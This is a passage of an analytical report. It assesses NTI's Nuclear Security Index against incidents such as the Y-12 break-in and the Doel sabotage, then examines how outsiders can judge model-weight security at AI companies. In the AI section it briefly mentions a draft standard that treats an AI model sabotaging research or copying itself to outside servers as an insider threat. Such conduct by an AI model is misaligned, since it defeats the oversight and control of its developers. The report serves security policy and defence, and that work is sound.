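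The Index has probably had a small effect, mainly by giving officials who already wanted better rules a list of what to ask for and a comparison to show their ministers. NTI lists the improvements made since each edition, but these lists don't establish whether the Index caused them. A ministry's own record that it had adopted a rule because of the country's score would be stronger evidence.

### Points that are cheap to earn

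A government that cared only about its score would begin with questions it could satisfy without changing much at its nuclear sites.

| What earns credit | What it demands of the government | Could the score rise without better security at home? |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator uses the term "security culture" | Add a phrase to a rule or annual report | Very easily |
| The country contributes to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund | Make a payment | Easily, though the money may help other countries |
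| Staff must report suspicious behaviour | Write a rule, then train staff and follow up reports | Yes, if the government stops at the rule |
| Guards and outside forces must hold joint exercises every year | Write a rule, then bring guards, police and soldiers together | Yes, but only if the government ignores its own rule |
| Operators must test cybersecurity every year | Write a rule, then make operators pay for regular tests | Yes, but only if nobody enforces it |
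| The stock of weapons-usable material shrinks | Remove, convert or use up the material | Hardly, since there is less to steal |

India pledged $1 million at the 2012 Seoul summit, which earned it credit in the index without changing security at Indian sites. The government may well have made the pledge to support the IAEA's work rather than to raise its score. No clear case has emerged of a government changing a nuclear security rule only to gain points.

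Many governments don't seem to be pursuing even the easy points. NTI encourages countries to cooperate through the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Romania set up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine halted an earlier initiative. Joining is far easier than guarding a reactor, but only 63 countries in the Index are members, according to NTI, compared with 89 in the earlier initiative. Russia, China and India are not members, and a slightly higher score is unlikely to outweigh their political reasons for staying out.

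Even fewer governments have taken the harder steps. No country has introduced a requirement for joint exercises since 2023, and only Finland and Switzerland have begun to require them every year. Both countries already had some of the best scores for protection against sabotage, and they now rank first and third.

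## Checking the ratings against known security failures

If the Index measures protection, countries with high scores should suffer fewer thefts, break-ins and acts of sabotage than similar countries with low scores. The evidence needed to test this properly isn't available, so outsiders have to rely on a few known failures, some correlations, and how well a similar index for disease performed.

### What a proper test would need

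One way to check the scores would be to compare them with an independent measure of protection. Ideally, one team of mock attackers would try the same raid in every country and record how often the guards stopped it. Reviews by foreign experts would be a good substitute, but governments rarely publish them in full. NTI noted in 2012 that confidentiality rules also make it difficult for the IAEA to publish an assessment of an individual state's security.

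The ratings could also be checked by counting failures, but only if there were many of them. Suppose seven serious failures became known among the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, five in the lower half of the ranking and two in the upper half. This would be weak evidence for the Index, because if scores had nothing to do with security and each failure was equally likely to happen in either half, the upper half would still have two or fewer about 23 percent of the time. With 70 failures split 50 to 20, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

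Minor incidents are common. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2013 that the agency received reports of more than a hundred thefts and other unauthorised activities every year, according to NTI (2014). But these included incidents with radioactive material that nobody could make into a nuclear bomb. Governments also choose whether to take part in the IAEA's incident database. The Index counts taking part as one of its voluntary commitments, so a country that joins can raise both its score and its number of known incidents.

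A bigger problem is that security failures are more likely to become public in open countries. For example, ten open countries might have 4 serious failures in total over a decade, of which 80 percent become public, while ten closed countries have 12, of which 10 percent become public. The public record would show about three failures in the open countries and one in the closed ones. A researcher who trusted that record would conclude that the open countries were worse at security, even though they had a third as many serious failures.

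A fair test must also use the country's score at the time of the failure. Governments often tighten their rules after an embarrassing failure, so a later score might be high because of it. The three cases below each use the last edition NTI published before the failure.

| Failure | Edition in force | Overall score and rank | Score and rank for security and control measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Y-12, United States, July 2012 | 2012 | 78, joint 13th of 32 | 100, joint 1st |
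| Guards missing patrols, United Kingdom, reported December 2013 | 2012 | 79, joint 10th of 32 | 100, joint 1st |
| Sabotage at Doel 4, Belgium, August 2014 | 2014 | 79, 10th of 25 | 73, 14th |

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for the American weapons programme. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium storage building. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at it until a guard arrived, but they did not get inside the building.

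The Department of Energy's inspector general reported the following month that security cameras had been out of order and that the guards who were supposed to make up for them had responded badly to alarms. Some officers heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance work.

Six months earlier, NTI had given the United States 100 on all five indicators of security and control: physical protection, accounting, personnel, transport and response. These scores may well have been correct under NTI's criteria, since American rules were detailed and demanding. But none of the questions could have revealed a broken camera or a guard who had stopped taking alarms seriously, and neither would a question about whether the rules required mock attacks.

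The break-in at a uranium store did not lower the American score for security and control. In the next edition, NTI ranked the United States first in this category with a score of 98 and, after rescoring, reported no change since 2012. The country's overall score fell by one point, but Deccan Herald's *Nuclear report shows better safekeeping* attributes the fall to the United States excluding a facility from safeguards.

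In mid-2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that efforts to overhaul security after the Y-12 break-in had lacked a "clear vision", according to *GAO Critical of NNSA Lack of 'Vision' for Security After Y-12 Incident* (Jacobson, 2014). The auditors also described many changes at the agency responsible for Y-12, but two years after the break-in the government still had no convincing plan. The United States still ranked first in the category.

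The failure at Y-12 shows that a perfect score for security and control does not guarantee good security at every site. NTI assumes only that countries with good rules are more likely to have secure sites, and one failure is consistent with that. Still, Y-12 was a particularly bad place for practice to fall short of the rules, since few American sites had more reason to be well guarded.

The case also weakens NTI's assumption that military control means strict vetting in secretive countries. In 2014 NTI cited Y-12 as a reason not to take the security of military material for granted, and pointed out that civilian contractors guarded some of it in the United States. It also mentioned the deputy commander of American nuclear forces, who lost the post over gambling-related allegations. Yet NTI's research partner still applied the assumption to Israel and North Korea in 2023.

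### Sleeping guards in Britain

When NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, introduced the second edition in January 2014, she said that guards at an important British nuclear weapons facility had missed patrols because they slept through part of their shifts (Rohlfing 2014, *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at the Launch*). She mentioned this to avoid singling out countries near the bottom of the ranking.

The United Kingdom scored 100 for security and control in 2012 and 93 in the new edition, which still placed it joint second. Neither edition had an indicator for security culture. NTI has since added one, and its question about assessing staff attitudes comes closest to covering the problem of guards sleeping on duty, but guards are unlikely to admit to this in a survey.

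This case is the weakest evidence of the three. Rohlfing described a news story in a single sentence and did not mention any theft or intrusion. It is also slightly reassuring that the missed patrols came to light, because they would have gone unreported at a site where nobody checks whether guards do their rounds. At most, the case is a second example of a country with excellent rules whose guards did not follow them.

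### Sabotage at Doel

In August 2014, an insider at Belgium's Doel nuclear plant sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor's steam turbine by opening a valve that drained its lubricating oil, causing the turbine to overheat. The valve was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and no radiation escaped.

Belgium had just made the largest gain of any country with weapons-usable material. In January 2014 NTI raised its overall score by seven points and its score for security and control by 17. NTI attributed the gain to new security legislation, Belgium's joining of an international agreement, and a shrinking stock of nuclear material. NTI gives a country credit for a rule as soon as the rule exists, but if good rules improve security, they may take years to do so, because operators have to install equipment, train staff and vet existing employees.

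The 2014 edition covered only theft and explicitly excluded sabotage, so the sabotage at Doel cannot count as a failed prediction. The closest that edition came to a relevant score was its indicator for insider threats, since the same vetting and supervision can deter a thief or a saboteur.

Today's questions would reveal more about the rules, but probably not enough to identify Doel as vulnerable. The question about cameras and the two-person rule covers only the inner areas, so it might miss a valve in the turbine hall. The sabotage ranking encourages operators to match protection to the radiation that sabotage could release. This is sensible, but it could leave a turbine relatively exposed, even though damage to it can be very expensive.

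NTI suggested in 2026 that the failure to charge anyone pointed to an inadequate process for reporting suspicions. That is possible, but the failure is weak evidence for it. The saboteur may have given colleagues no reason for suspicion, or several people may have had access to the valve, with no evidence of which one opened it. A camera or the presence of a second person might have helped identify the saboteur even where a duty to report would not.

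### Why the tie in 2012 proves little

The United States and Belgium both scored 78 overall at the time of the Y-12 break-in, and both had a serious failure within three years. The American total combined 100 for security and control with 22 for quantities and sites, while Belgium had 85 and 50. The failures also differed, since one involved outsiders at a weapons complex and the other an insider at a power plant. The matching totals and the two failures therefore don't show that the countries were equally secure.

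The tie between the United States and Belgium disappeared when NTI rescored 2012 for the next edition. Subtracting the changes that NTI reported in 2014 from the 2014 scores gives rescored 2012 totals of 78 for the United States and 72 for Belgium. New questions and corrected answers lowered Belgium's 2012 score for security and control by 29 points, from the 85 that NTI had originally published to 56.

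Anyone testing the Index against real failures would have to choose between the original and rescored versions, and either could be reasonable depending on the question. The original score shows what NTI could have told the public before the failure, while the rescored version probably describes the rules better. If the choice changes which countries count as high scorers, a handful of incidents is too few to show whether the Index works.

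### High scores and good government

NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology Theft and Sabotage* gives three correlations between NTI's scores and other measures of countries, for the 22 countries in the main theft ranking in 2023. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in scores that a straight line can account for.

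| Compared with | What it measures | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The World Bank's regulatory quality indicator | How well people think a government makes and carries out policies and regulations | 0.89 | 79% |
| The 2022 Global Peace Index, reversed so that higher means more peaceful | Conflict, safety in society and militarisation | 0.87 | 76% |
| Gross domestic product per head | Average income, in US dollars | 0.76 | 58% |

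These correlations are very strong, and they have two possible explanations. One is that well-governed, peaceful and rich countries do protect nuclear material better. They can afford good equipment, their regulators enforce rules, and their guards are probably harder to bribe. If so, the correlations are mildly encouraging, because the Index ranks countries roughly as a measure of protection should.

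The second is that the Index partly measures governance. Some of this is by design, since political stability, effective governance and corruption contributed 12 of the 100 points in 2023, and an independent regulator another 7.8. The questions on political stability include armed conflict and violent unrest, so the Index also overlaps with the Global Peace Index. Militarised countries with nuclear weapons lose points twice, because they tend to do badly on peacefulness and have large stocks of nuclear material.

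But the overlap is too small to explain correlations this strong. Suppose that the 12 points matched the World Bank's indicator perfectly and the rest of the score was unrelated to it. If the parts of the score varied independently and by similar amounts, the correlation would be less than 0.3. Including the regulator would raise it to a little over 0.4. Much of the remaining score must therefore also rise with good governance.

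This still doesn't establish the first reading, because good governments may publish more. A competent regulator puts its rules online, answers researchers' questions and sends reports to the United Nations, and each of these can raise its country's score. If a badly governed country had equally strict rules in a classified decree, it would get a lower score and the correlation would look the same. The correlations also come from only 22 countries, and a few extreme cases, such as North Korea and Switzerland, may account for much of their strength.

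Readers could learn a little more by setting the weights for the risk environment and the independent regulator to zero in NTI's spreadsheet and recalculating the correlations. This would remove the most obvious overlap, but it would not show whether higher-scoring countries protect their sites better or publish more about their security. That would require evidence from inside the sites.

Even on the more favourable reading, the overall ranking is less informative than it seems. Someone who knew only the World Bank's figures could have predicted most of the differences between countries in 2023. The answers to individual questions are more useful, because readers cannot infer from a country's good government whether it requires annual cybersecurity tests.

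### A health index meets a pandemic

NTI helped build another index whose subject did face a large public test. In October 2019 it published the first Global Health Security Index with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their preparedness for infectious disease, using public information to answer 140 questions. As in the nuclear Index, many questions asked whether a country had a particular law, plan or institution. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

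COVID-19 began to spread a few months later, and both countries soon reported very large numbers of deaths. Two countries are too few to test the ratings, but the pandemic affected almost every country at about the same time, so researchers could compare ratings with outcomes across many countries, which they cannot do for nuclear security.

The early results were poor. In *Epidemiology & Infection* in 2020, Najmul Haider and colleagues compared countries' scores with how quickly they detected their first case and their reported deaths per million by July. The scores predicted detection times poorly. They correlated only weakly with deaths (0.31), and in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths.

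A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. It used estimates of infections and adjusted for differences such as population age. Scores on preparedness indices had no meaningful association with infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government, trust in other people and low corruption were all associated with fewer infections.

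In 2023, however, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* that better-prepared countries had lower mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used excess deaths, the number above what would normally be expected, because many countries had not tested enough people to count COVID-19 deaths properly. They also adjusted for age, since rich countries with high scores tend to have older populations. The result did not hold with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the study's researchers had also worked on the index.

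The scores appear to have had at best a modest relationship with how countries fared. Reported deaths made the index look worse than it was, but it was still not a reliable guide after correcting for this.

NTI and its partners have defended the index by saying that it measures capacity and does not predict results. According to the methodology for the 2026 Africa Health Security Index, a continental edition of the same index, the effects of an outbreak also depend on political decisions, the type of disease and chance. This defence is reasonable, since a country can have excellent laboratories and a president who ignores them. But it also limits the value of the scores, because most people care about a country's preparedness only if it is likely to help.

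The index originally used scoring weights recommended by experts, which gave less importance to health systems and the risk environment. Both turned out to matter a great deal in the pandemic, so in 2021 the index's developers gave all six categories equal weight. They argued that factors should count equally when nobody knows for certain which ones matter most.

That argument applies even more strongly to nuclear security, where there are far fewer outcomes to learn from. Yet NTI's nuclear Index still used expert scoring weights by default in 2023. Equal weights also involve judgement, since someone has to choose the categories. But NTI could report more prominently which nuclear findings hold under both sets of weights.

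The questions have also changed. The 2026 African edition has 190 questions for 54 countries, including one that now distinguishes between response plans with funding and plans for which researchers could find no funding. A nuclear index could similarly ask whether a regulator has enough money and inspectors to enforce its rules. According to the African methodology, public sources cannot show the average time between identifying an emergency and responding to it. NTI has the same problem with the time that police or soldiers would take to reach a nuclear site.

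### How far the lesson carries

The Global Health Security Index's scores were not good predictors of how countries fared in the pandemic, even though experts thought its questions were sensible, as they did the nuclear Index's. This is a warning for the nuclear Index, because the two share a publisher and much of their method, and both infer what countries can do largely from public documents.

Nuclear rules are also likely to be more closely related to results, because they are much easier to enforce than pandemic advice. The course of a pandemic depends on millions of people, who can ignore advice to stay at home. A rule that requires two people in a vault applies to a limited number of staff on a fenced site, whose manager can lose a licence.

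Nuclear security is also harder to judge from national scores. National averages matter for a virus because it spreads through a whole country, but a thief needs only one weak site and can choose when to attack. Belgium could have had excellent security at every other plant in 2014 and still suffered the same sabotage at Doel.

Researchers could partly correct for missing COVID-19 deaths because most governments record deaths from all causes. Nuclear security has no equally good substitute for missing incident reports. Unexplained shortfalls in stocks of nuclear material are perhaps the closest, but they may be measurement errors. Outsiders can also see very little of the material held outside civilian programmes, which NTI estimated in 2014 was about 85 percent of all weapons-usable material. If high-scoring countries seem to have more security failures, it may be because they are more open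 about them.

### What the scores can support

None of this makes the Index useless. It does mean that some claims based on it are much safer than others.

| Claim | Support from the Index |
|---|---|
| A country has ratified a treaty or made a public commitment | Very strong, because anyone can check |
| A country's rules require background checks | Strong if researchers found the rule, but a zero may only mean that they did not find one |
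| A government gives others good reasons for confidence in its security | Fairly strong, because the Index scores several kinds of openness directly |
| Sites in a country with many security rules are better protected than sites in a country with very few | Moderate, and weaker if the second country is secretive |
| One country's plutonium is harder to steal than that of a country a few places lower | Weak |
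| A particular site is secure | None |

The fourth claim matters most to people who want to prevent a theft, and it depends on the assumption that rules usually affect practice. That assumption is plausible, and none of the known cases refutes it. But NTI has not been able to test it against results, so it rests mainly on common sense about how regulated industries work.

Inspectors and auditors are a better source than the index for judging security at a particular site. In 2014, someone worried about the uranium at Y-12 would have learned more from the Government Accountability Office's criticism than from the American score of 98.

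## What outsiders can learn about security at AI companies

Security at the companies that develop the most advanced AI is similarly hard for outsiders to judge. These companies hold something that could do great harm if stolen, and they keep most details of its protection secret. Their security involves protecting models, research and computer systems against theft and tampering. They publish much more about whether their models behave safely, which is a separate question.

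### What a thief would want

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called model weights, that computers adjust during training. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a model, a thief who copied its weights would need only enough computers to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards against misuse are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

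A nuclear operator may notice a missing kilogram of material at the next stocktaking, but an AI company can't detect stolen weights by counting its files, because copying leaves the originals in place. The company's main advantage is that a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about half an hour at a gigabyte per second, but 23 days at a megabyte per second, so limiting how fast data can leave gives defenders time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme meant to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Such limits help less if there are copies elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

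Training methods are harder to guard because an employee can give one away in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole the best methods could save years of work.

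An attacker may also want to change a system. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want companies to protect the data that goes into their models, because an attacker could use it to plant a hidden flaw. They also treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers as a distinct form of insider threat.

### RAND's five security levels

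In its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND defined five levels of security by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
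| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

A nuclear design basis threat also describes an attacker, but governments keep it secret. RAND's scale is public and general, so a company could name the level it has reached without revealing how it defends itself.

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff of leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts helped to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then placed a defence at the lowest level where the corresponding attackers scored above 1. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but agreed much less about physical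 intrusion, human spies and the most capable states, so the lower levels are better supported than the upper ones. The experts also broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk.

RAND lists the minimum measures that each level would probably require. It offers these lists as benchmarks, not as a complete standard that an inspector could use as a checklist.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the scale to training methods, adding six ways of stealing them, such as looking over someone's shoulder or getting a former employee to talk. At level 3 they recommend a programme against insider threats and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. At level 4 they add strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. The experts at their workshop consistently ranked human spying and careless talk as the most serious threat.

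Thiergart and colleagues lead a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would require companies to keep weights on a network with no outside connections, physically limit how fast data could leave, and have two people present in the most sensitive areas. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

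### What companies say about their own security

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these and lists the security of model weights among the elements they share. In many frameworks, the developer promises a certain level of protection if a model reaches a certain capability.

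Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the framework recommends security slightly above level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone make weapons of mass destruction. It recommends level 3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it. But the framework adopts only RAND's goals and principles, not its lists of measures, so readers can't use those lists to work out what Google DeepMind has installed.

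A safety framework is good evidence of what a company has promised. It resembles a published nuclear regulation, except that the company writes its own rules and can change them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Companies could also weaken or drop their promises about security.

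Companies may also mention security when they release a model, such as in its system card, a report on the model's abilities and tests. These statements describe protection that the company says it already has, but they tend to be short. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares several. Google DeepMind said it had reached security level 2, which the post describes as credible but unexplained. OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but did not say which attackers it could stop. xAI said its security would stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state, which the post calls very implausible.

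Outsiders' own guesses are broadly consistent. The same post puts OpenAI slightly above level 2, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company had reached level 3. But companies may have improved since, and neither guess replaces an inspection. Even an outsider who has read every public statement has little basis for deciding whether a company is at level 2, which stops opportunists, or level 3, which stops a disgruntled engineer.

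### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reduces catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar provisions on reducing risks, and the Illinois law also requires a yearly third-party audit.

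The California law allows a company to remove details from what it publishes if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is better for outsiders than silence because they can see that something is missing, even if they cannot judge it.

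California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine makes a specific promise more believable, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, because it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" security than a promise to check every employee who can read the weights.

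In the European Union, a company can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory promises adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's life and must name the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, which is close to stating its place on RAND's scale. Its measures must also guard against insider threats, protect unreleased weights and include checks that the security works.

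Most of the answers go to the EU's AI Office. Signatories give the office their frameworks but need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with serious risks. They may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials may therefore know which attackers a company plans for without the public knowing.

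Neither system guarantees that the public will hear about a theft. Under SB 53, companies must report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident if the theft leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might not have to be reported. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches more broadly, including weight theft, but those reports also go to officials.

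### Certificates, incidents and other clues

A security certificate shows that someone outside the company has checked something, so its value depends on what they checked. Amazon, for example, says in its framework that it protects its encryption keys with a service certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The certificate is good evidence about the service, but it does not establish that every copy of the weights is encrypted or that few people can use the keys. Broader certificates, such as ISO 27001, cover how an organisation manages information security, but only within a defined scope, which may not include the computers that train new models.

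Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty shows that a company welcomes reports about the systems it lists. A large number of payments could mean that the systems are poor or that the people testing them are skilled. Bounties also leave out many of the attacks that worry RAND's experts, such as bribing engineers. The AI Safety Index scores bounties, but only those for problems with the behaviour of AI models, so a high score is weak evidence that the weights are safe from theft.

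Incident reports are the most direct evidence of failure, but there are few of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing leaks of models from Meta and Mistral. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are better evidence of what can happen after a company shares its weights than of how well it guards its own computers.

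The short list of incidents is only slightly reassuring. According to RAND, most advanced attackers remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so a company may not know that it has a theft to report.

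Job advertisements offer a small clue about a company's plans. A company that advertises for an insider-threat investigator probably has or wants the kind of programme that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect at level 3. But it may never fill the post, and a company with a full team has no reason to advertise.

Current and former staff know much more, and they are almost the only public source on whether people follow the rules. An engineer could reveal that researchers routinely share passwords, which would not appear in any framework. But staff may have signed confidentiality agreements, may hold a grudge, and usually see only part of the company. They also have a good reason to keep quiet about a weakness that an attacker could still use. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee to disparage the company, so a lack of complaints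 does not prove that a company's security is good.

Security staff talk to researchers in confidence. Senior people from AI companies helped RAND define its levels, and the acknowledgements in the draft level 5 standard include the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic. This suggests that both companies take the subject seriously, but it does not show what level either has reached, and the draft states that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

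### How existing ratings treat security

The AI Safety Index is the broadest current rating of AI companies. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none of them devoted to protecting model weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess companies' investment in such protection because the information is "rarely disclosed publicly". It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their AI systems. These assessments mainly concern what an attacker could do with a model, and much less whether an attacker could steal one.

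Security enters the rating through an indicator called Risk Treatment, which covers whether a company has measures for controlling access to its models, preventing misuse and providing positive evidence of safety. The evidence comes from published frameworks. Expert reviewers give each company a single grade for all four indicators on safety frameworks, with no fixed scoring weights. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI got a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Nobody can work out a security score from these grades, because a reviewer might have raised Anthropic's grade for its security promises or for something else.

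Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They are also the top five in the overall ranking, which is explained a little by the AI Safety Index counting a response as an indicator. Similarly, the ten governments that checked their drafts in 2023 are now the top ten in NTI's main theft ranking. The survey would not have revealed much about security even if all nine companies had answered, since its headings are whistleblowing, outside safety testing, internal use of models, and safety practices.

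The non-profit SaferAI has the most detailed public scores for security. Stelling and colleagues, who worked on the rating there, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Several of the criteria concern containment, their term for security against the theft or escape of a model.

| What SaferAI looks for in a framework | Scores reported in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| A description of how secure the company must be at each level of capability | G42 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
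| The same requirement in measurable terms | Google DeepMind 50%, and only one other company above 0% |
| Security measures, overall | Amazon 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| Proof that the measures are good enough | Amazon 50%; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%; eight of the twelve at 10% or less |
| Checks by a third party that they are good enough | Anthropic and OpenAI 25%, with no substantive process at the others |

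A single security score would hide differences like the one between Meta and OpenAI. Meta described the protection its most dangerous models would need but said little about how it would provide that protection. OpenAI described measures in some detail for models below its highest level of danger but did not say how much security would be enough. A company needs both measures to protect its models and a goal for judging whether those measures are enough.

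SaferAI scores what a company has written, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. Amazon came first partly because its framework spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards. xAI got no credit for a sentence about "appropriate information security standards". The scores are therefore good evidence of which company explains its security better, but weak evidence of whose weights are harder to steal. Some of Amazon's lead may come from its large cloud business, which has long had to describe its security to customers.

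The scores in the table also reflect only what frameworks contained in late 2025. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised their frameworks since the December study.

Two other projects are less useful for judging security at AI companies. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch evaluated what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks, but as of July 2026 it had not been updated since September 2025, so it is too old to use for current security. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, not how well they protect them.

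### Scanning a company from the internet

Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate the security of thousands of organisations without asking them for information. They scan the computers that an organisation connects to the internet, looking for outdated software, badly configured servers and signs that hackers have taken over a machine. Insurers and business customers can use the results to compare organisations that would not give them access to internal systems.

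There is some evidence that this works for ordinary breaches. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Some recorded poor management, such as websites with untrusted security certificates or mail servers that would forward anyone's email. Others tracked how often the organisation's addresses appeared on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning other networks. The researchers trained a statistical model on some of more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014, then tested it on later ones. The model correctly flagged 90 percent of the organisations that had suffered an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others.

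The study tested its predictions on later incidents, so it was a real forecast, which no one has made for the NTI Index. But two of the seven researchers also worked for QuadMetrics, a company that assesses cyber risk, so the study is not fully independent evidence for such ratings.

When breaches are rare, a 10 percent rate of false alarms also means that most flagged organisations will not have one. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 organisations will suffer a breach. The model would flag 90 of them, along with 990 organisations that will not, so only about one in twelve flagged organisations would have a breach. This could still help an insurer set prices for thousands of customers, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to know whether one particular AI company is secure.

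The study's incidents were also very different from a theft of model weights. Most were website breaches, which helps explain why untrusted website certificates were such a useful warning sign. Liu and colleagues left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, and they say their method does not aim to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. These are some of the main dangers at RAND's levels 3 to 5. A scan cannot detect that an engineer has debts, that a foreign agency has placed a candidate in the research team, or that one person can copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

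A scan may not reach the right computers. A well-protected company would keep its weights on machines that no outsider can contact, so a scan would mostly cover its public website and email. When an organisation rents its computers, the scan may measure someone else's. Liu and colleagues had this problem with the website of Mansfield, Ohio, which ran on the network of the hosting company Linode. They had to use measurements of Linode's whole network, including its other customers. The same could happen with an AI company that trains its models in a rented data centre.

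Scans may still reveal something about a company's habits. When Liu and colleagues tested each group of measurements alone, the best predictor was how an organisation's record of malicious activity changed over time, including how quickly the organisation cleaned up. They suggest that this reflects people and procedures, which change slowly. An AI company that leaves hacked machines running for weeks is probably careless elsewhere too, so a bad result deserves attention. A good result is much weaker evidence, because a company can secure its website well and still let hundreds of employees copy its most valuable model.

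## Building a public-information rating of AI company security

Existing ratings of AI companies treat security as one topic among many. A rating devoted to security could use NTI's narrow questions about public documents and present its results the way an index of defence companies does. The design below is an untried proposal, and other people would no doubt choose some questions differently.

### An earlier attempt with three questions

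In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, including one to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked the commitments against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Its three yes-or-no questions on model weights were whether the company had cybersecurity practices for them, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it let only relevant staff access them.

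Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, Google and Amazon got one, and none got three. Anthropic was the only company to indicate that it had an insider threat programme.

A company could score zero simply because its documents were vague or missing. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had never promised to publish evidence on this subject. Some companies also developed few models of their own.

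The study also shows that yes-or-no questions can leave a lot of room for judgement. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers on the eight commitments and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76 percent, where random yes-or-no scoring would produce agreement about half the time. The researchers blamed the vague wording of the commitments and differences in how much detail companies published. A new rating should specify, for each question, what kind of document earns the point.

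### What carries over from the Index

| Category in the Index | Counterpart at an AI company | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
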